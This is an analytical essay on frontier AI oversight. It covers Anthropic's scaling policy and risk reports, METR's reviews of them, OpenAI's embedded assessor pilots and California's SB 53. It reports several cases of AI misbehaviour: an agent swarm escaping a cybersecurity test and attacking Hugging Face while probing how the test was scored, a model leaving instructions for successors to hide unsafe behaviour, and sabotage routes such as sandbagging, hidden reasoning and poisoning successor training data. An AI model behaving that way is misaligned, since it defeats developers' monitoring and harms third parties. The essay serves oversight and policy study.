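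Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report describing the threats it considers, the evidence on its models, the safeguards in place and its reasons for believing that the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the report is adequate. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The extra approval matters because that argument is the easiest to abuse.

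### The dispute over dropping it

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one developer can't make AI safe alone. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company also blamed politics, complaining that policy had "shifted toward prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth", according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

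Critics object more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the old rule in practice. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future agreements between companies and with governments harder to reach. In a second post, he calls flexibility the new policy's basic design principle and expects the text to have only some influence on what Anthropic does.

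GovAI narrowly sides with Anthropic. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow, though it says the result depends on how Anthropic uses its new freedom and how other companies react.

I put more weight on the loss of the old promise than GovAI does, because it let employees and outsiders ask a fairly simple question, whether the safeguards were ready. Under the new policy they have to ask whether the company's argument for going ahead is persuasive, and the people who most want to go ahead answer first. But nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise once doing so became very expensive. The company says it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals carried on.

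### What the frameworks say about competitors

A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations. Both involve what it calls a highly capable model, one that can automate AI research by its strict definition. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it must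 match their precautions before continuing. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't promise to delay.

These promises don't cover the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit to one.

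OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has a narrower clause. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser and has no equivalent of these conditions. It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they achieve little unless everyone adopts them, and says that the company's own adoption may depend on what others do. OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three to check from outside, because the company would break its own rule if it used the clause without saying so publicly.

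### Two developers and a conditional promise

An example with invented numbers helps explain why companies like these clauses. Larkfield, the developer of Heron, and its rival Brackwater have each finished a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each company can release its model now or pause for six months to build filters.

| Larkfield | Brackwater | Larkfield earns | Brackwater earns | Chance of an attack |
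|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | $5 billion | $5 billion | 0.2% |
| Pauses | Releases | $1 billion | $9 billion | 2.0% |
| Releases | Pauses | $9 billion | $1 billion | 2.0% |
| Releases | Releases | $5 billion | $5 billion | 2.2% |

Whatever Brackwater does, Larkfield earns $4 billion more by releasing. If Brackwater has already released its model, a pause at Larkfield also does little for safety, because an attacker needs only one unfiltered model. The chance of an attack falls from 2.2% to 2.0%. An unconditional promise would cost Larkfield $4 billion for that reduction, which looks like a bad bargain. (It may not be. If an attack would kill a million people, 0.2 percentage points is 2,000 lives on average.)

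A conditional promise can even remove a rival's financial reason to race. If Brackwater knows that Larkfield will pause regardless, it can earn $9 billion by releasing and only $5 billion by pausing. If it knows that Larkfield will copy its choice, it earns $5 billion either way.

This works only if each company can see what the other is doing. Larkfield has to decide whether Brackwater's filters are comparable to its own, perhaps from a system card and some rumours. It stands to earn $4 billion more if it decides they aren't, and Brackwater has the same incentive. Two companies that would both prefer to pause could therefore both release because each suspects the other. Outsiders could have checked the old promise by examining Larkfield's own safeguards, but the new one also depends on Larkfield's opinion of a competitor. The compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose would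 help.

The case for a competitor clause is also much weaker for some dangers than for others. If Larkfield pauses, a biological attacker can switch to Brackwater's model. But each unsafe model adds its own risk of escaping its developer's control, so Larkfield can remove its share of that risk by pausing even if Brackwater doesn't.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic halted or delayed some of its work twice in 2026, after dropping the promise. The policy's clauses on competitors probably did not require either pause.

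The first followed incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains models, for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and that both companies asked METR to review what went wrong. Roon, a commentator who many believe is an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but told the companies to act "proactively" next time, before they lost control of anything.

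On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. The company raised its standards for starting training, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

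Amodei refers to "costly delays". Their effect on Anthropic is hard to estimate from outside, but he says leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it, unless its rivals slowed down too. Anthropic also went public eleven days before the announcement, so it now has public shareholders who may object to delays.

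These pauses are evidence against the view, which thezvi attributes to many observers, that Anthropic will no longer do anything for safety that seriously interferes with business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further, claiming that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead and that its example pushes rivals to improve. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is a plausible account of how commercial pressure could help safety, but his evidence is his own recollection.

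A voluntary pause is also weaker than the promise it replaced. The old policy would have required Anthropic to wait until its safeguards were adequate. In 2026 it chose when to stop and for how long, and it can choose differently when a rival is further ahead. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also quotes him as writing that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution.

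### When the policy requires an outside review

Anthropic must have an outsider review a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

The first condition sets a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this definition in July. A model does not meet it if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down by as much. Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets the definition. For the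 second condition, the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can judge that a report omits too much.

Anthropic also selects the reviewer, though it must consult the board and get the trust's approval. A reviewer needs experience in testing for dangerous capabilities. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not be related to, live with or be romantically involved with anyone at the company. The organisation's income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The policy doesn't stop Anthropic from paying the reviewer, and it has no equivalent of Gujarat's central pool or random assignment. The trust's approval is the main protection against Anthropic choosing a lenient reviewer.

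The policy's rules on what reviewers can see are better than its rules on when a review is required. Together, the reviewers see the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights. Anthropic can't withhold material from them just because it is sensitive. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and whether the public redactions are fair. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

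A negative review doesn't prevent Anthropic from going ahead, however. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this.

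The policy provides two other checks. Anthropic promises to commission the outside review of procedures about once a year. In addition, at least 200 employees receive each Risk Report unredacted and could object if the public version were misleading. Before July, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted version, but Anthropic said that some information had become too sensitive for such a large group.

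### METR's review of the pilot sabotage report

METR had begun reviewing Anthropic's reports before version 3.0 introduced these rules. The first it reviewed was a pilot report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's wishes, that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model hiding a weakness in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

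For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams and samples of data from its tests. METR also sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, interviewed key employees and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the tests behind it. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

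METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had said that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so signs of a hidden aim would probably show up in the reasoning it wrote out. METR replied that a model might pursue a simple harmful aim with almost no reasoning, and so write nothing down. Anthropic had also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable than it was, because an unreliable model gets less access and fewer chances to do harm. METR disagreed because it thought a model might underperform while waiting for a better opportunity.

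Anthropic changed the report during the review. An earlier draft of METR's comments listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic revised some passages and answered other objections in conversation or in writing. METR also asked it to summarise some redacted evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, but kept the estimate secret. METR considered the redactions reasonable and told readers that all of them were marked.

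In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold requiring one. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a revised version that Anthropic sent it on 3 March, and published the two reviews together. On the revised version, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but said more analysis would improve it in places. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version.

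### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's sharpest criticism so far concerns Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. The model was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, who were asked whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

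METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. The form's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule out the danger.

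Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one participant had never answered the question directly. METR had no evidence that the company had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up on only the worrying answers could bias a survey even if everyone involved was honest.

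METR also objected to the argument itself. It said that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because AI could still speed up progress enormously if it ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. Evidence from public use exists only after a release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model.

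METR removed one significant and one minor issue from the updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1%.

While METR was piloting the process, Anthropic could veto publication of the entire review. This power was much broader than the policy allows for a required review, where the reviewer has to withhold only confidential information. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. But a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked. In future, METR wants the company to be able to redact parts of a review but not block it.

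The reviews also depend heavily on Anthropic's honesty. METR could ask questions and compare documents, but it often had to accept the company's account of its monitoring and training. thezvi doubts that anyone could set requirements for risk reports that a determined developer couldn't game, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

The other difficulty is speed. METR began its official review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR had to add that neither the report nor the review applied to it.

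## Outside investigators and embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic started from documents the company had written about itself. OpenAI let outside investigators in after an attack in July 2026. A swarm of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools, had escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

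### Six days at OpenAI

Two members of METR's staff investigated the attack together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, reports that they had two days on site at first. OpenAI later invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

METR published the findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, credits METR with revealing the scale of the incident. OpenAI published its own report the same day, so it's hard to tell how much the public would have learned without the outside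 investigators.

Three people couldn't have read all 70,000 messages in six days. At one message a minute for eight hours a day, they would have read about 8,600 between them. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report acknowledges have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong and overconfident. He also admitted that he and his colleagues lacked good ways to understand what a large group of agents is doing and why. Explaining the aims of the agents under investigation required interpreting their messages, so that explanation is probably less reliable than the counts of messages and agents, which a simple program can produce.

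METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies do supply access and tokens, the units in which developers measure model use.

### What outside testers could do before the attack

OpenAI has let outsiders test its models since GPT-4. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms. Testers received early versions of a model, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and several could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published, checking it for confidentiality and accuracy. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI released, the contract's terms are also confidential.

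The outsiders had some influence. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked them to review its method for estimating the most harm a malicious user could do with the model. OpenAI changed the method in response to some suggestions and explained why it rejected others, much as the Institute of Medicine had asked guideline committees to do.

METR was still under a non-disclosure agreement when it evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) warned readers at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text.

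Testers also tended to start only when a model was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before any customer uses it. How much harm it does depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester with access only to the model can't inspect. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

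Apollo's remedy is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. Apollo wants assessors to have the same access as employees. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which also studies AI risks. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, an outsider needs the training data to find out whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

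According to the same article, many researchers in the field think outsiders permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the attack. The Peach Bottom case gives this idea some support, since engineers on every shift found what INPO's visiting inspectors had missed. But the engineers got a result only by going to the NRC, and an embedded assessor who finds a problem will also need someone to report it to.

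### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier AI companies to check whether a promised slowdown was real. Under the terms Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings simply because they were unfavourable.

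OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day and promised "employee-like access". The phrase is vague because employees' access depends on their role, and some can't open a model's weights. METR later suggested a more useful standard, the access an employee studying similar questions would typically have.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need to talk to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also fears that auditors who have a badge and a desk and join the staff for drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

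Both of Chiodo's points are reasonable, but a company can't fully satisfy both. An assessor who never meets the staff will miss a great deal, but daily contact may lead an assessor to see things their way. Short and colleagues' study of factory audits suggests that familiarity does some harm, but not much.

Ten days after the pledges, OpenAI named four areas of work for assessors and seven principles, which include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is sensible for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct, because withholding it makes nobody safer.

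### The dismissal of three safety researchers

By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

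The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which the researchers gave their side. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He had been warning for months that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and he believed these warnings were the real reason. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang thought the remaining staff would conclude that working closely with outsiders could cost them their jobs.

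OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

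The public can't tell who is right. OpenAI didn't say what the further breach was, but employers often keep such matters private, so its silence isn't evidence of a pretext. The researchers know what their managers told them but not necessarily what the investigation found. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, the dismissals probably made other employees more careful around outsiders.

Balesni later said that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access, and that he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all after Altman's promise.

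### The four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California had just sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September.

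| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | Analysis of models' inner workings to find faults during training |
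| Length | Four months, six people | Unclear | Six weeks from early December; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models and intermediate versions, training code and data, monitoring records, staff whom OpenAI selects | Intermediate versions of the model and records of training, tests and monitoring, all from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
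| Payment | Unclear | None, under METR's own policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Right to publish | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, without results on internal-only models | Lessons and findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

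UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI recently found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will examine four claims about such subversion: that training didn't reward it, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. To assess the first claim, Apollo needs to see which behaviour was rewarded in training, and OpenAI agreed to provide code, data, reasoning traces and rewards from training runs.

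In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents, using Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope it agreed with METR was "less expansive". Within the chosen training run, however, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. They have agreed only provisionally on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

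Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the agreement in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

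The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is a serious limit. Apollo argued for embedding mainly on the grounds that the worst risks may arise inside a company before release. Transluce can study at least one model at that stage, but only OpenAI and the committee will learn the results. The agreement allows Transluce to report on released models and on how OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions.

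### What assessors can do with what employees tell them

In its pilot, Apollo can't publish a claim based only on an employee's remark. It must either establish the fact independently or obtain an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

For example, an engineer at Larkfield, Heron's developer, might tell an assessor that monitoring of the company's internal copy of Heron was switched off for two weeks in March. If the assessor's agreement covers the monitoring logs, she can check them and publish what she finds. Otherwise she has to ask Larkfield to attest that monitoring was off. If Larkfield refuses, she may report that the company declined to attest, but readers won't learn about the gap in monitoring.

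A decent argument for the rule is that the engineer may have misremembered, or may not know that a second system was running in those two weeks, and a published error would be unfair to the company. A careful auditor would look for confirmation anyway. But the rule also lets the company learn what the assessor has heard, and the company can often guess who told her.

Employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved face a greater obstacle. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if one of them contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under that rule, assessors will seldom hear what employees haven't told their managers. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the approved list, and that there is a process for obtaining statements about things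 assessors learn informally.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack, where they could look for worried discussions among staff without asking anyone to come forward. They depend instead on records the company has selected and people it has approved.

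### The right to disclose one's own limits

Apollo Research has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. It calls this right "meta-transparency", and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as essential to the agreement. Transluce has a similar right. It will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions, following an AI Evaluator Forum standard for documenting evaluation conditions.

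Such a right matters because a finding of no subversion is easy to misread. It is reassuring if Apollo searched a year of internal use, but nearly worthless if Apollo saw only a week of records that OpenAI had picked. Under the contract excerpts from 2025, an assessor would have needed OpenAI's permission even to describe the agreement, so the new terms are clearly better in this respect.

Apollo complained publicly less than three weeks after the announcement. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, three of Apollo's four claims would be almost impossible to assess, because they concern tests, internal use and the detection of hidden reasoning.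 Researchers at Nightingale also doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two sides may partly be talking about different things, since OpenAI had divided the work into two stages and described access only for the first.

The complaint made the dispute public but didn't get Apollo any more access. OpenAI can accept the embarrassment and keep the scope as it is. The threat of an unfavourable footnote will work best on a company that needs the report to convince readers such as regulators or customers.

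### No pilot checks OpenAI's own framework

All four pilots concern models, or the tests and monitors that OpenAI applies to them. thezvi objects that none covers what he considers an evaluator's primary job, checking whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which it sets out in its Preparedness Framework. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the pilots may verify particular claims, but nobody is carrying out a compliance review.

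Suppose assessors at Larkfield confirm that Heron doesn't deceive its users and that the company's tests for deception are sound. They could still miss that Larkfield released Heron before its safety officer had read the results, because nobody asked them to look at the release decision. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, so a compliance reviewer there would want to know whether they had done so and why.

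The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the pilots a poor choice. A company can comply fully with its framework and still train a model that attacks another company, and the assessors may find problems that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. OpenAI has also said that Transluce's follow-up should cover how test results inform decisions to release a model. That would be closer to a compliance review than anything in the first phase.

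The pilots seem to fall between the first and second levels of the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. Assessors see unreleased models, training records and parts of safety cases, which is more than the first level offers. But the second level also includes access to decision records and to staff in several departments, which no pilot clearly provides.

### OpenAI's case for its protocols

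OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it wrote its protocols with input from the assessors, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use, though the company doesn't claim to have given them full access. According to ITPro, OpenAI hopes the assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

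Security is the best reason for limiting access. An outsider who can open a model's weights or its training code could leak them, deliberately or not. Slack also contains personnel matters and commercial plans unrelated to safety. OpenAI may withhold material because of security risks, technical infeasibility or intellectual property, but it has promised Apollo that it won't withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

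The security argument supports some of the limits better than others. It is a good reason to make assessors work on site and on company devices, as Transluce will. It doesn't explain why an employee with a concern should have to let the company know before speaking to an assessor who has already passed its screening. "Intellectual property" could cover almost anything in a training run. The promise not to hide unfavourable data is hard to enforce, because an outsider who hasn't seen the data can't tell why the company withheld it.

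Korbak, who handled the relationship with METR from the inside, believes that OpenAI is quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise". He argues that embedded auditing works only if the auditors have the same access as employees and aren't just hired for a specific job. thezvi agrees that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilots. They will look like a sensible beginning if the company widens their scope in 2027, as it says it intends to.

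### What Anthropic has in place

Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators first, but TecnoAndroid wrote in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first company to put the idea into practice. This section therefore compares Anthropic's promises and existing reviews with a programme that OpenAI has begun.

Amodei's standard for evaluators' access, which is the access that the company's own risk teams have, is broader than anything in OpenAI's pilots. Both companies keep the right to redact proprietary information, and both say they won't remove a finding because it is unfavourable (OpenAI at least in its agreement with Apollo). Chiodo objected to Anthropic's right to redact before any evaluator had arrived, saying that a company which reserves the right to hold material back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strict, since few people would want an evaluator to publish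 the details of how to steal a model. Edwards is more persuasive when she says that redaction decisions will be political and commercial, not technical.

Anthropic's existing arrangements centre on documents, and METR often had to rely on the company's account of what happened in training. Apollo and METR can now examine some of OpenAI's training records directly. But Anthropic commits in its policy to an outside review of its procedures about once a year, a kind of check that OpenAI's pilots do not include. A developer that combined access to training records with a review of procedures would cover both the model and the company's conduct.

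### Who pays the evaluators and what else they need

OpenAI says its policy is to offer to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or in credits for using its models, and never to make payment depend on the results. Some decline, and two non-profits, METR and Transluce, take no money from OpenAI for this work. Transluce also publishes an independence policy. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which usually restrict moves between an auditor and the company it audits.

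Refusing payment removes only part of the problem that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat, where factories chose their own auditors. OpenAI chose all four assessors, and any organisation studying its unreleased models needs its permission to continue. An assessor who takes no fee may still hesitate to criticise OpenAI harshly if they hope for broader access later. So far this dependence hasn't silenced anyone entirely. METR told its readers in June that OpenAI had to approve its post, and Apollo complained about its access during its pilot.

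Two of the assessors have possible conflicts of interest. Apollo promotes a monitoring product called Watcher and, in its pilot, assesses whether OpenAI's monitoring works. A negative finding could help sell Watcher or annoy a possible customer, so Apollo could be biased in either direction. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks like contract work because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make the models safer, but an outsider should treat it as help for the developer rather than as a check on it.

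The teams are also small. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack, and six from Apollo will cover training, testing and internal use. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, since otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. By that standard, six people can examine a few claims closely but can't audit a frontier developer.

Embedded assessors may also find that the models behave differently around them. In August Transluce reported that models adapt to whoever they believe is using them, and that they tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. The effect was small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer ones. A model could easily mistake an assessor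 working inside OpenAI for an employee. Records of ordinary use would help her check for this, if her agreement lets her see them.

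## California's law that developers follow their own frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes a large developer's own safety framework legally binding. The law has required OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework since 1 January 2026, though none of the assessors inside the company has the job of checking whether it does. Unlike New York's health department, which read every hospital's sepsis protocol before it took effect, California does not approve frameworks in advance.

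### Whom the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which have trained or started to train such a model and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. A start-up with a frontier model but lower revenue therefore doesn't need a framework, although it must still report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about each model.

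The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

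### What a framework has to contain

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics. These include the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of model weights, its response to incidents and the risks of using a model internally. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house.

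The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, but the law doesn't set thresholds or specify how strong safeguards should be. Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, could keep its threshold of "significant" help for an amateur weapon-maker without ever defining "significant".

Similarly, the framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, and the report it publishes with each new model must state how far they were involved. Larkfield could comply by truthfully reporting that nobody outside the company had tested Heron. The Seoul pledge of 2024 left companies the same freedom, but in California a company that lies about its assessors now breaks the law. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the late amendments removed that requirement.

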